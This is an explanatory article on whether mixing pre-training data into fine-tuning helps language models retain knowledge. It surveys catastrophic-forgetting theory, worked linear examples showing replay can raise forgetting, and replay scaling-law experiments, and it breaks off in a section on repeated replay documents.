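# Does repeating pre-training data during fine-tuning help a language model keep what it knows?

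## What counts as repetition, and how retention is measured

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text from the text before it. In pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, developers run the network over a very large general corpus and keep adjusting its weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to improve its predictions. A pre-trained model will usually complete "Milan is a city in" with "Italy", because sentences to that effect are common in the corpus. In fine-tuning, developers continue training the same model on a much smaller dataset chosen for a particular task, subject or style. For example, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, pre-trained their largest model on 100 billion tokens and fine-tuned it on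 at most 30 million.

Fine-tuning changes the weights that store what a model has already learned, so the model can get worse at things it used to do well. When it gets much worse, researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts that in 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed that the many small weight changes for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on older tasks. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen found that they did not. They taught a small network the sums in which one of the numbers is 1, then the sums in which one of them is 2. After a single round of training on the twos, the network could no longer answer the ones. Even its answers to 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets, went badly wrong in the first rounds. The forgetting is called "catastrophic" because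 people forget far less in the same position.

Van de Ven and colleagues point out that the same network learns both tasks if the trainer interleaves them, so lack of capacity does not explain the failure. In the 1990s researchers tried two sorts of remedy. One was rehearsal, which mixes old items into the new training. The other was to reduce the overlap between the parts of the network that old and new items use, so that changes made for one don't affect the other. Researchers proposed both for the same problem, but only rehearsal involves repeating old items, which is a reason to use the word "repetition" carefully.

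Rehearsal now usually goes by the name of replay: mixing old training data, or data like it, into later training. Bethune and colleagues describe the mixture with a single number p, the replay fraction. Each training example comes from the pre-training set with probability p and from the fine-tuning set otherwise, so that training minimises

(1 − p) × loss on the fine-tuning data + p × loss on the pre-training data,

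where loss is the model's average prediction error. At p = 0 this is ordinary fine-tuning, and the largest p they tried was 5%. Most people who use replay want to protect old abilities, although *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) is chiefly about what replay does for the new task.

### Five kinds of repetition

In exact replay, the trainer adds text from the pre-training corpus to the fine-tuning mixture unchanged. For example, the corpus might contain a web page that says Milan is in northern Italy. If the same page is in the fine-tuning mixture, the model processes both the fact and its original wording a second time.

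The trainer might instead use a new page from the same source, such as another article from the same web crawl. This is called distributional replay. The new page may not mention Milan, but any reasonably large sample of the web will include a fact as common as which country Milan is in, so for such facts it hardly matters whether the pages are old or new. It matters a lot for a fact that appeared on only one page in the corpus, because a new sample will almost certainly miss it. The mixture formula covers both old and new pages, since a random draw from the pre-training distribution may or may not be a document the model has already processed.

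A fine-tuning example has factual overlap with the pre-training corpus if it states the same fact, even in different words. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned a model on short questions such as "Where is Paris located?", with "France" as the answer. The question "Where is Milan located?" may never have appeared word for word in the corpus, but it still has factual overlap because the model can already answer it. The same question about a hamlet that the model cannot place has no factual overlap.

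Two texts can also be alike in subject or form without sharing any facts. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, combined "Bergamo" and "Pasadena" to name an invented place, Bergadena, and taught a model that it is in Greece. No corpus contained that fact, but the name resembles a city's, and the model represents it internally much as it represents real cities. The researchers compared these internal representations using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction. Before fine-tuning, invented names of this type had an average similarity of 0.71 to real cities, compared with 0.45 for random labels such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

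The same fact can be written in different forms. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that a model trained on "The capital of X is Y" may give the right answer after "The capital of X is" but fail after "The capital of X:". The theory in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) treats syntax and factual content as separate components of a text, so a fine-tuning set can resemble the pre-training data in syntax but differ greatly from it in factual content, or the reverse.

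Finally, verbatim repetition happens within the fine-tuning set. Trainers often make many passes, or epochs, over a small dataset, and each one shows the model a sentence such as "Bergadena is in Greece" in the same words. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* includes runs with up to 64 passes over the target data, the new material that fine-tuning is meant to teach, before overfitting set in. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) directly compares this kind of repetition with the alternative of stating each fact in varied wording. Neither approach requires any pre-training data, so a dataset can be highly repetitive in this sense even if every fact in it is new to the model.

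Published work uses terms such as "overlap" and "redundancy" inconsistently. *Koala* (2023), a searchable index of pre-training corpora, defines overlap as runs of words that a text shares with the corpus. More than 55% of the two-word sequences in the answers of PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, occur in the corpus at least 100 times. By that measure, nearly all English repeats pre-training to some degree, and a sentence that wrongly places Milan in Spain overlaps about as much as one that places it in Italy. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) uses "redundancy" to mean putting the same reasoning examples into both pre-training and fine-tuning, while *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* uses it to mean the model's loss.

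### Three measures of retention

The easiest measure to compute is the rise in pre-training loss. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the tokens in a sample of pre-training text. Bethune and colleagues treat this number as a proxy for general knowledge and its increase during fine-tuning as the amount forgotten. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) reports results for a model with 405 million weights, pre-trained on an English-language collection called the Pile. After further training without replay, the model's loss on the Pile rose by 0.27 when the new data was a similar collection and by 1.39 when it was German text. In natural logarithms, a rise of 1.39 means that the model gave the correct next token, on a geometric average, about a quarter of the probability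 it gave before; a rise of 0.27 corresponds to about three quarters.

The pre-training loss can be measured without a list of questions, and it responds to small changes. But it averages over every token, and few tokens complete a statement of fact. A model could forget where Milan and many other cities are with hardly any effect on the average. The average would also rise if the model drifted towards a new style of writing but kept its facts. Replay has a built-in advantage on this measure too, because the mixture formula includes the pre-training loss in the quantity that training minimises. A low loss after replay is therefore weaker evidence that the model has kept its facts than it appears to be.

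A more direct method is to ask the model questions before and after fine-tuning, which requires deciding what it knew to begin with. Gekhman and colleagues asked their model, Google's PaLM 2-S, each question ten times, each time after a different set of four worked examples. Each time, they recorded one answer generated by always choosing the most likely next token and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. They graded a fact "HighlyKnown" if the first kind of answer was right all ten times, and "Unknown" if none of the answers was ever right. Two intermediate grades cover the rest. Of the questions in their source dataset, 24% were HighlyKnown and 36% were Unknown.

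Kaplan and colleagues kept only those two extremes and held some HighlyKnown facts out of the fine-tuning data. They measured retention as accuracy on these held-out facts. Holding facts out matters because fine-tuning on a fact gives the model practice with it. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) follows 43 pairs of terms and codes from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of biological terms, that a model matched correctly before fine-tuning. Pairs that were also in the fine-tuning data went wrong at about a tenth of the rate of pairs that were not. Testing only the repeated pairs would have greatly understated how much the model forgot of the others.

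The starting point for measuring loss matters almost as much. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on Alpaca, a collection of instructions with sample responses, its accuracy on held-out facts fell from 82.0% before training to 79.5% at the end, a loss of about 2.5 points. But scores in these experiments rose at first, presumably because early training taught the model the format of the answers. Measured from the best score across their Alpaca runs, 86.9%, the loss is 7.4 points. A user would notice the 2.5-point loss, but the 7.4-point figure is probably closer to the damage, since the gain from learning the format hides part of it.

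The third measure follows single questions. Suppose that a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly before fine-tuning and 60 afterwards. Its accuracy has not moved, and yet this may have happened:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Wrong before | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The model lost 15 correct answers and gained 15, so its total is still 60, but it retained only 45 of the original 60, or 75%. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) made such counts for many released models in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They argue that averages mislead because facts are not interchangeable. If a model forgets a fact about Milan, learning one about Turin does not help someone who asks about Milan.

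In *Synthesis by Design* (2025), Qwen-2-7B fell from 46.2% to 39.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, after fine-tuning on synthetic data. The share of questions that went from right to wrong was larger than the net loss of 6.5 points, so some others must have gone from wrong to right.

With multiple-choice questions, some of these changes are due to chance. Suppose each of the 100 questions has four options and the model guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer. Sixty correct answers would then include about 47 that it knew and 13 lucky guesses, out of 53 guesses. Harmon and colleagues estimate the changes due to chance by multiplying the share of lucky guesses by the overall error rate after training. Here that is 13.3% × 0.4, or about 5 questions, so about 10 of the 15 losses would be real.

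This correction looks too small for a model that has kept most of its knowledge. If the model can answer the same 47 questions before and after fine-tuning, and guesses at random on the other 53 each time, each guessed answer has a 1/4 × 3/4 chance of going from right to wrong. About 10 losses would then appear without any forgetting. Open questions, where the model has to produce "Italy" without seeing any options, largely avoid this problem.

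Question-based tests measure whether the model gives an answer, not whether its weights still hold it. Jang and colleagues' finding about "is" and the colon implies that one wording can miss a fact that another would retrieve. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reports that removing a single direction of change from each fine-tuning update restored recall of old facts that the model had stopped giving.

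### The claim that less repetition preserves recall

No published paper appears to state directly that a model keeps its factual recall best when fine-tuning repeats as little of the pre-training data as possible. The closest statement is Kaplan and colleagues' conclusion that "forgetting grows with the overlap between new and stored facts". But they use "overlap" to mean the closeness of internal representations, as between Bergadena and Milan, so their conclusion is not advice against restating what a model already knows.

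Another possible source is the "avoid repetition" heuristic, which concerns repeats within one training set. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes it as a habit carried over from pre-training. By contrast, *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* recommends that instruction tuning use knowledge close to the pre-training data, and that anyone teaching a model new facts avoid formats far from that data.

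What the claim predicts depends on which repetition one has in mind.

| Kind of repetition | What minimising it would involve | What the claim then predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact replay | Keeping the original documents out of fine-tuning | A model that gets none of its old text back recalls Milan's country better than one that gets some |
| Distributional replay | Keeping out fresh text from the same sources too | Training on the target data alone preserves more facts than training on a mixture |
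| Factual overlap | Dropping examples whose facts the model already knows | Training on unknown facts does less harm than training on known ones |
| Similarity of domain or format | Choosing names, subjects and phrasing unlike those in pre-training | "Loc_fcfb46ee is in Greece" does less harm than "Bergadena is in Greece" |
| Verbatim repetition | Showing each example once, or in new words each time | One pass, or varied wording, does less harm than many passes over the same lines |

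These predictions can differ for a single dataset. A thousand differently worded questions about cities the model can already locate would have complete factual overlap but no verbatim repetition or replay. If the cities were replaced with invented ones, the factual overlap would disappear but the similarity would remain.

The last row is also ambiguous about which facts the model has to recall. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* teaches a model invented facts one after another and then tests the earlier ones, so its measure of retention covers facts from fine-tuning rather than pre-training facts like the Milan example. The timing of the test also matters. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) examines whether the benefit of repeating examples, visible right after training, lasts through another round of fine-tuning.

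## Theory: when overlap between old and new data raises or lowers forgetting

In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly how overlap affects forgetting in a very simple model, linear regression with more weights than examples. An input x is a list of numbers, and the model's prediction is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by a weight. Evron and colleagues assume that one ideal set of weights, w*, gives the right answer on every task, old and new. But a task has fewer examples than the model has weights, so many other sets of weights also fit it perfectly, and training usually ends at one of those.

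Let e be the weight error, meaning the current weights minus w*. The prediction for x is then wrong by e · x, so once the model has learned a task, e is perpendicular to all of that task's inputs. Gradient descent, the standard training method, can only move the weights in directions that the current inputs span. If it runs until the new task's error is zero, it removes the part of e that lies in the span of the new inputs and leaves the rest:

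e after training = e before − (the part of e in the span of the new inputs).

For a single new input x of length 1, the removed part is (e · x)x. Forgetting is the squared error on the old inputs after this step.

In the linear model, forgetting can occur only when the new inputs partly overlap with the old ones. If the new inputs are perpendicular to all the old ones, the change in the weights does not affect the old predictions. If the new inputs lie entirely within the span of the old ones, the model already predicts them correctly, so training changes nothing. This second case is the linear counterpart of fine-tuning only on facts that the model already knows.

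### Why forgetting can peak at intermediate similarity

The simplest version has two tasks, each of which fixes the weights in every direction but one. Let θ be the angle between the two undetermined directions, and let e have length 1 after the old task. Training on the new task shrinks e to length cos θ and turns it by θ, so the squared error on the old task becomes

cos²θ × sin²θ.

This peaks at 0.25 when the angle is 45° and falls to about 0.03 at both 10° and 80°. At 10°, the tasks are nearly the same, so e barely changes direction. At 80°, the two tasks together almost determine the weights and leave little error.

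Evron and colleagues also studied what happens when training keeps returning to whole tasks. With two tasks, every further switch multiplies the error by cos²θ. The error falls at every angle between the tasks, but more slowly when they are similar. After nine switches, it is about 0.001 for tasks at 45° and still about 0.039 for tasks at 18°, so nearly identical tasks become the worst case. With any number of tasks in a repeating cycle, the worst possible forgetting tends to zero as the cycles continue, so in this model repeating old tasks in full always works eventually.

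Neural networks show a similar peak. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) reports seemingly conflicting results from image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A network first trained to distinguish two kinds of object, such as ships and trucks, forgot less when the second task was also about objects than when it was about animals. But when the first task had two animal and two object classes, the network forgot more about the classes that resembled the second task.

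They explained this with a model in which the second task changes only the network's last layer, an approximation they based on their finding that the layers nearest the output cause most of the forgetting. The output for an old input x then changes by

−η × the sum, over new examples x′, of overlap(x, x′) × error signal(x′).

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The overlap measures how similarly the network represents the two inputs. The error signal is how fast the loss on x′ rises as the network's output for x′ increases. The minus sign means that training moves this output in the direction that lowers the loss. The error signal is zero if the network already handles the new examples. Forgetting requires both the overlap and the error signal to be non-zero, because otherwise the old output does not change.

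On this account, a network trained only on objects represents animals as moderately similar to objects, so training it on animals causes the most forgetting. If a network has already learned to separate animals from objects, it represents them far apart, and training on one causes little forgetting of the other. Similarity therefore depends on what the network has learned as well as on the data. Ramasesh and colleagues tested the idea by blending the images and labels of a dissimilar second task with those of the first, in varying proportions. Forgetting was worst at intermediate proportions. Replay, however, keeps old and new examples separate and gives each its own correct label, so this result is not evidence against it.

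*Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (Lee, Goldt and Saxe, 2021) controls task similarity exactly. A "student" network learns two tasks in turn, each of which is to imitate a different small, fixed "teacher" network. The overlap V between the teachers' first-layer weights ranges from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). Unlike in Ramasesh and colleagues' model, the student's internal features can change during training, but forgetting was still worst at intermediate V.

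Lee and colleagues also separated similarity of features from similarity of readout, the way a network turns features into an answer. For example, sorting digits into odd and even needs much the same features as sorting them into low and high, but a different readout. When they varied one kind of similarity and held the other fixed, forgetting usually peaked at intermediate similarity. Identical tasks led to the least forgetting in the long run, but tasks with unrelated features and the same readout had the lowest maximum forgetting during training. The same two datasets could therefore rank differently in a test soon after fine-tuning starts than in a test at the end.

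The peak also depends on the size of the model. Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024), in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Over-Parameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, analysed a linear model whose second task is a partly scrambled copy of the first: the labels stay the same, but a random rotation acts on a share α of the input dimensions. If the data occupy d dimensions and the model has p weights, then β = 1 − d/p measures how oversized the model is. For the worst choice of dataset, and after scaling, the expected forgetting is

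α[2 + β(α³ − 6α² + 11α − 8) + β²(−5α³ + 22α² − 30α + 12) + β³(5α³ − 18α² + 20α − 6)],

plus a correction that shrinks as p grows. For an enormously oversized model (β close to 1) this reduces to α²(1 − α)², which peaks at α = 0.5. For a model with only just enough weights (β = 0) it is 2α, so forgetting simply rises as the tasks become less alike.

Forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity only when the model is very oversized. Even with ten weights for every dimension of the data (β = 0.9), the formula gives 0.061 at α = 0.5 and 0.119 at α = 1, so the least similar task still causes the most forgetting. The peak requires such a large model because a random rotation turns a direction almost perpendicular to where it started when the space has very many dimensions, and this causes little forgetting. With few dimensions, the rotation tends to leave the direction at an intermediate angle,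 where forgetting is greatest.

Goldfarb and colleagues found some evidence of this in small networks trained on handwritten digits. They made each new task by shuffling the pixels in a central square of the 28-by-28 images. A network with 400 units per hidden layer forgot most when the square was 16 to 24 pixels wide. With 20 units, full shuffling did about as much harm as partial shuffling. But Ramasesh and colleagues saw hardly any effect of width on forgetting when they varied their networks' size about tenfold. They used tasks of one fixed similarity, so their result doesn't rule out a change in the shape of the curve, but it suggests that width is a poor stand-in for β.

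These results are evidence against any general rule about how similarity affects forgetting. Making new data less like the old increases forgetting when the two are nearly identical but reduces it when they are already fairly different. The latter case would fit Kaplan and colleagues' finding that city-like names do more damage than random labels.

### How replay can increase forgetting

*Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting* (Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in the linear model, training on some old examples alongside the new ones can increase forgetting of the old task, even when the data contain no noise and a single set of weights solves both tasks.

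Our own example uses a model with three weights. The old task's inputs are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). After the model learns them, its weight error is (0, 0, 1), which is perpendicular to both. The new task has one input, (√0.8, 0, √0.2).

Without replay, training removes the part of the error that lies along the new input. The dot product of the two is √0.2, so the error becomes

(0, 0, 1) − √0.2 × (√0.8, 0, √0.2) = (−0.4, 0, 0.8).

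The squared error on the old task is 0.4² + 0² = 0.16, all of it on the x axis.

Now suppose the trainer also replays one old-task input, (√0.75, 0.5, 0). The final error must be perpendicular to both the new input and the replayed one, which leaves one possible direction. Projecting (0, 0, 1) onto it gives (−0.25, 0.43, 0.5), and the squared error on the old task rises to 0.25.

| Replayed inputs | Final weight error | Squared error on x axis | Squared error on y axis | Total |
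|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−0.4, 0, 0.8) | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| (√0.75, 0.5, 0) | (−0.25, 0.43, 0.5) | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| Both axes | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The replayed input mixes the two axes. Replay corrects the model's prediction for that mixture by adding an error on the y axis, which had none before, to cancel the error on the x axis. The weights move closer to w*, with the squared length of the error falling from 0.8 to 0.5, but more of the remaining error points towards the old inputs. In the angle formula, replay moves θ from 27° to 45°, the worst value.

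The replayed input in this example makes forgetting worse, as would 84% of the directions in the old task's plane. If the trainer picks a direction at random from that plane, the average error rises from 0.16 to about 0.18. Replaying the x axis alone would have reduced the error to zero.

Mahdaviyeh and colleagues prove that replay can increase forgetting, both in the worst case and on average. In the worst case, an adversary chooses the tasks and the replayed example. One input occurs in every task but the last, and another occurs in only one of those earlier tasks. Without replay, training on the last task causes errors only on the rare input, so the average error over the earlier tasks shrinks towards zero as their number grows. Replaying the rare input moves the error onto the common one, so the average stays at a fixed level however many tasks there are.

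For the average case, they draw the old examples at random and replay a random selection of them. Their three-dimensional construction is our illustration in a different orientation, with the new input much closer to the plane of the old ones. They prove that replaying one random example multiplies the expected forgetting by at least 1.4; the exact factor is about 4. Without replay, though, expected forgetting is low, at about 0.016 for a weight error of length 1. A second theorem covers high dimensions and allows up to one replayed example for every fifteen dimensions. Its proof guarantees an increase of only a fraction of one per cent, so it shows that replay can do harm in high dimensions but not that the harm is large.

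They also give conditions under which replay can't increase forgetting. One is that there would be no forgetting without replay, since the model then has no error on the replayed examples and they don't change it. For two tasks, replay also can't increase forgetting, on average over possible w*, if every angle between their undetermined directions is at least 45°. A little replay can increase forgetting when the tasks are close together, because it can push the angle up towards 45°. Enough replay to span the old task always removes the forgetting.

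Their network experiments partly support this. On regression tasks like those in the proofs, with 3 and 50 input dimensions, replaying a few examples made a network with one hidden layer forget more than replaying none, but forgetting fell again with many. In a test on handwritten digits, a network learned to tell 0 from 6 and then 1 from 7. Replaying two old examples increased forgetting by a statistically significant amount over 80 runs, and replay began to help at four examples. When the network instead learned to tell 0 from 1 and then 6 from 7, replay helped from the start. In a third test, the second task used the same digits as the first, rotated by 45°. Replaying a single 4 reduced forgetting by about 3%, while replaying a single 5 made no clear difference.

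In all of these experiments, the replayed examples, however few, had as much total weight in training as the new data. A network trained repeatedly on the same two images of digits at that weight will fit them closely, which is quite different from adding a small share of varied old text to a fine-tuning set. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replay reduced forgetting in language-model tests, whether the replayed text was real or generated by the model.

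### When replaying everything is not enough

In the linear model, replaying too few old examples can cause harm, but replaying all of them is safe. *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (Ding, Xu and Ji, 2026) shows that a non-linear network can forget even with full replay. The paper studies a two-layer network that learns a series of classification tasks, training at every stage on the data of all tasks so far. Each example consists of a signal, which carries the label, and pure noise.

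The network can fit its training examples by learning the signal or by memorising the noise in each one. Ding and colleagues prove that it can classify an early task correctly at first and later fall to roughly chance on new examples of that task, if the noise it memorises from later tasks outweighs the signal relevant to the early one. A task that the network failed to learn at first can also become learnable later, when related tasks have added enough signal.

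In this model, more similar tasks lead to less forgetting because their signals reinforce one another. In a simulation with weak signals and almost unrelated tasks, the network forgot the first task despite full replay, and raising the correlation between tasks to 0.3 or 0.7 reduced the forgetting. In the linear model, by contrast, unrelated tasks are safe because that model leaves out noise. Ding and colleagues do not compare full replay with no replay, so their theorem shows that replay's protection is limited, but not that replay does harm.

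### The training objective

So far the objective has been to fit a fixed set of examples. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) study other objectives in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*. They describe a model's outputs as a mixture of two bell curves, one for old behaviour with weight β and one for new behaviour with weight 1 − β. The curves are δ standard deviations apart. The model can forget because β falls to zero or because the old curve moves from its correct position.

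Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of the examples in the dataset, which is equivalent to minimising the forward KL divergence. If the dataset is entirely new, the loss increases with β, the share of probability that the model still gives to the old distribution. When the old and new distributions do not overlap, this increase is exactly log(1/(1 − β)). Training therefore drives β to zero, no matter how well the model had learned the old behaviour. Overlap slows the decline, because some new examples could equally well have come from the old distribution, but β still ends at zero. If a share λ of the training data is replayed old data, β ends at exactly λ.

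Some reinforcement learning methods, which train a model on its own outputs, minimise the reverse KL divergence instead. If their target includes the old behaviour, β settles at its share in the target. Training can then disturb the old curve only through outputs that could belong to either curve. The bound on this effect contains the factor exp(−δ²/8), which is 0.61 at δ = 2 and 0.0003 at δ = 8, but it also grows with the distance between the curves. Once the new curve is in place, the product of this factor and the distance is largest at δ = 2, so the guarantee is again weakest at moderate similarity.

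Under this objective, replay only adds some old behaviour to nearly every training batch and does not change the ideal solution. With 5% replay and batches of 64, for example, the chance that a batch contains no replayed examples is below 4%.

### Assumptions that fail for language models

In the mixture theory, a model produces old and new outputs without prompts, and β is the share that are old. But when someone asks a language model where Milan is, whether it answers correctly depends on the probability of "Italy" after that question. A model could stop producing web pages unprompted, so that β falls to nearly zero, and still answer correctly. The theory therefore explains changes in what a model tends to produce better than it explains lost facts. It also doesn't imply that 1% replay preserves only 1% of what a model knows, and in experiments small replay fractions preserve far more than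 that.

The linear results depend on fixed features. Evron and colleagues note that they also hold for very wide networks in the "neural tangent kernel" regime, where training barely changes the internal representations. Fine-tuning a language model can change these representations, so the angle between old and new data may shift during training. Lee and colleagues' student network also changes its features and still shows the peak, which is some reassurance, but the version they solved exactly has two hidden units.

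The linear model is also trained on each task until its error is zero. Pre-training never reaches zero error, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty, and fine-tuning often stops after a few passes. The proof of harm depends on the model fitting the replayed example exactly while fitting its neighbours worse. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues note that a small learning rate or regularisation, which discourages large weights, might change the pattern, but they did not test this. The theory also assumes that one solution fits all the tasks perfectly. Real data can violate this assumption, because a fine-tuning set may contradict the pre-training corpus about who holds an office or what a word means.

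It is also unclear which size regime applies to language models. They have billions of weights, but their pre-training corpora usually contain many more tokens than that, so they are not obviously oversized in the sense of β close to 1. A small fine-tuning set, however, has far fewer examples than the model has weights. Goldfarb and colleagues' formula does not cover this combination because it gives both tasks the same number of dimensions.

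Finally, the harmful cases involve only a handful of replayed examples, whereas even 1% of a 30-million-token fine-tuning run is 300,000 tokens of old text. That sample will include common facts but miss most of the rare ones. If the exchange of errors in the worked example happens in language models at all, it most likely affects rare facts that resemble the replayed ones but are absent from the sample. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues point to a parallel in human memory, where recalling some items in a category makes people more likely to forget the others. Testing the model on facts kept out of the replay data could reveal this kind of forgetting, but measuring the pre-training loss probably would not.

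## Experiments that mix pre-training text into fine-tuning

Researchers who use replay with language models usually add varied old text and keep it to a minority of the training, unlike in the small-network tests where Mahdaviyeh and colleagues saw replay do harm. In almost every experiment with language models, the model forgets less than it would without replay. The amount of old text needed varies between experiments. Most of them measure only the loss on pre-training text, not recall of particular facts.

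### Early rules of thumb

The idea that 1% replay is enough goes back at least to Scialom, Chakrabarty and Muresan (2022), in *Fine-tuned Language Models are Continual Learners*. They took T0, a model already fine-tuned on 50 datasets of written instructions, and taught it new tasks such as writing haiku and simplifying text. Without replay, T0 lost most of its skill on a separate set of test tasks. When they mixed in 0.25% of the old training data, its scores on those tests hardly changed, and at 1% they stayed flat. A version with 11 billion parameters learned eight new tasks in a row this way and reached 99.8% of the performance it would have had if trained on each task separately.

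This 1% is a share of each old dataset, whereas Bethune and colleagues' p is a share of the training mixture. T0's trainers counted 100,000 examples per dataset, so by the paper's formula, 1% of all 50 datasets is 50,000 old examples. A new task has at most 100,000, so old examples make up at least a third of the mixture. They were also instruction examples, not pre-training text. Still, T0 kept its ability on test tasks that were never in the rehearsal data, so replay can protect abilities that the replayed examples don't directly train.

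*Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* tested replay in continued pre-training on hundreds of billions of new tokens. It used 5% replay when the new data was another English collection and 25% when it was German, which had caused about five times as much forgetting. With these fractions and a learning rate that rose again and then fell, a 405-million-weight model matched, on average, a model trained from scratch on the old and new data together. A 10-billion-weight model did the same in the English case. The paper recommends no universal fraction and advises trying several on a short run, because the differences between them appear early. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used 30% replay when it trained its V2 model on 6 trillion further tokens, and another team used 60%.

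### A formula for forgetting

Bethune and colleagues varied the replay fraction more systematically. They pre-trained five models, with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights, on the web corpus RedPajama V2. They then fine-tuned each model on 12 kinds of text, including scientific papers from arXiv, court opinions, emails and computer code. For each kind, they used five amounts of target data, from 300,000 to 30 million tokens, and five replay fractions (0, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 5%), for a total of 1,500 runs across all models and kinds of text.

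A model that trains repeatedly on such a small dataset eventually memorises it. Its loss on unseen text of the same kind falls at first and then rises, and the researchers measured forgetting at the lowest point, where a sensible user would stop. By then, 1% replay had prevented most of the rise in pre-training loss, with almost no effect on how well the model learned the new text. They found that one formula fits the results for each kind of text:

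L = L0 + A·D^β / ((1 + B·p)·N)^α + E

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for arXiv papers |
|---|---|---|
| L | Loss on pre-training text after fine-tuning | |
| L0 | The same loss before fine-tuning | |
| D | Number of distinct tokens of target data | |
| N | Number of weights in the model | |
| p | Replay fraction | |
| A | Overall scale of the forgetting | 1523 |
| β | How steeply forgetting grows with more target data | 0.30 |
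| α | How steeply it shrinks with a larger model | 0.74 |
| B | How much each unit of replay helps | 544 |
| E | A rise that remains even for a very large model | 0.06 |

Forgetting grows with D because a model with more target data can train for longer before it overfits, so its weights move further. In the formula, replay multiplies the model's size by 1 + B·p. For arXiv papers, this factor is 6.44 at p = 1%, so that amount of replay reduces forgetting as much as making the model 6.44 times larger would. Bethune and colleagues suggest that a fraction p of the weights stays devoted to pre-training text and handles it B times more efficiently, but they did not look inside the models to check this interpretation.

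The constant E comes mainly from a change in learning rate rather than from the new data. Pre-training ends with a very low learning rate, which lowers the loss further. Fine-tuning in these experiments used a higher rate, which undoes part of that improvement even if the model trains only on pre-training text.

Take the smallest model, with 41 million weights, and 9 million tokens of arXiv papers. Then D^β is about 122 and N^α is about 430,000, so without replay the middle term is

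1523 × 122 / 430,000 ≈ 0.43.

With 1% replay, the denominator grows by a factor of 6.44^0.74, or about 4, and the middle term falls to 0.11. With 5% replay, it falls to 0.04. After adding E, the loss rises by 0.49 without replay and by 0.17 with 1% replay. This means the probability the model gives the correct next token falls, on a geometric average, to about 61% of its former value without replay and 84% with 1% replay. For this small model, 1% replay prevents most of the forgetting but not all of it. The largest model has a middle term of only 0.03 without any replay.

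The benefit varies greatly with the kind of text. For the same model and the same 9 million tokens, the published coefficients give these values for the middle term:

| Target data | Without replay | With 1% replay |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated maths problems | 1.04 | 0.04 |
| arXiv papers | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Code from GitHub | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| English Wikipedia | 0.11 | 0.05 |

The coefficients are rounded, so these values could be off by 10% or more, but they differ from each other by much more than that. The maths problems, which are very unlike web text, cause the most forgetting and gain the most from replay. Wikipedia, which is closer to web text, causes the least forgetting. These results don't show the peak at intermediate similarity that appears in some of the theory, which agrees with Goldfarb and colleagues' result for models that are not enormously oversized. However, Bethune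 and colleagues could have missed a peak because they did not place their 12 kinds of text on a scale of similarity.

The formula's average error is 0.49%. When the researchers fitted it only to models of up to 334 million weights and datasets of up to 3 million tokens, it predicted the results for larger ones to within 0.83%. These percentages understate the error in predicted forgetting because they are relative to the whole loss, most of which is L0, which the researchers measured beforehand. If the loss is about 3, an error of 0.83% is 0.025, nearly as large as the middle term for the biggest model. The formula is therefore a good guide to forgetting in small models but a rough one for larger models.

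In one typical run with 1% replay, the model had trained on only about 600,000 tokens of replayed pre-training text by the best stopping point. Even the smallest model was pre-trained on more than 8,000 times as much text, so replay cannot have worked by reteaching the model its old facts one at a time.

Two explanations remain. The replayed text may keep the weights close to where they were, which would protect even facts that the sample never mentions. Bethune and colleagues lean towards this explanation when they describe the old data as an anchor. Or replay may mainly help the model predict the vocabulary, layout and style of ordinary web text, which would lower the loss a great deal but do much less to preserve facts. The loss would fall in both cases, so these experiments do not show which explanation is correct.

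### Fresh text and repeated documents

In the 1,500 runs, the model read each replayed document at most once during fine-tuning. Bethune and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which the old text had to repeat. They used the 41-million-weight model, arXiv papers and 1% replay, and limited the supply of old text to between 32,000 and 3.2 million tokens. A run that needs 600,000 tokens of replay would go through the smallest pool about 18 times.

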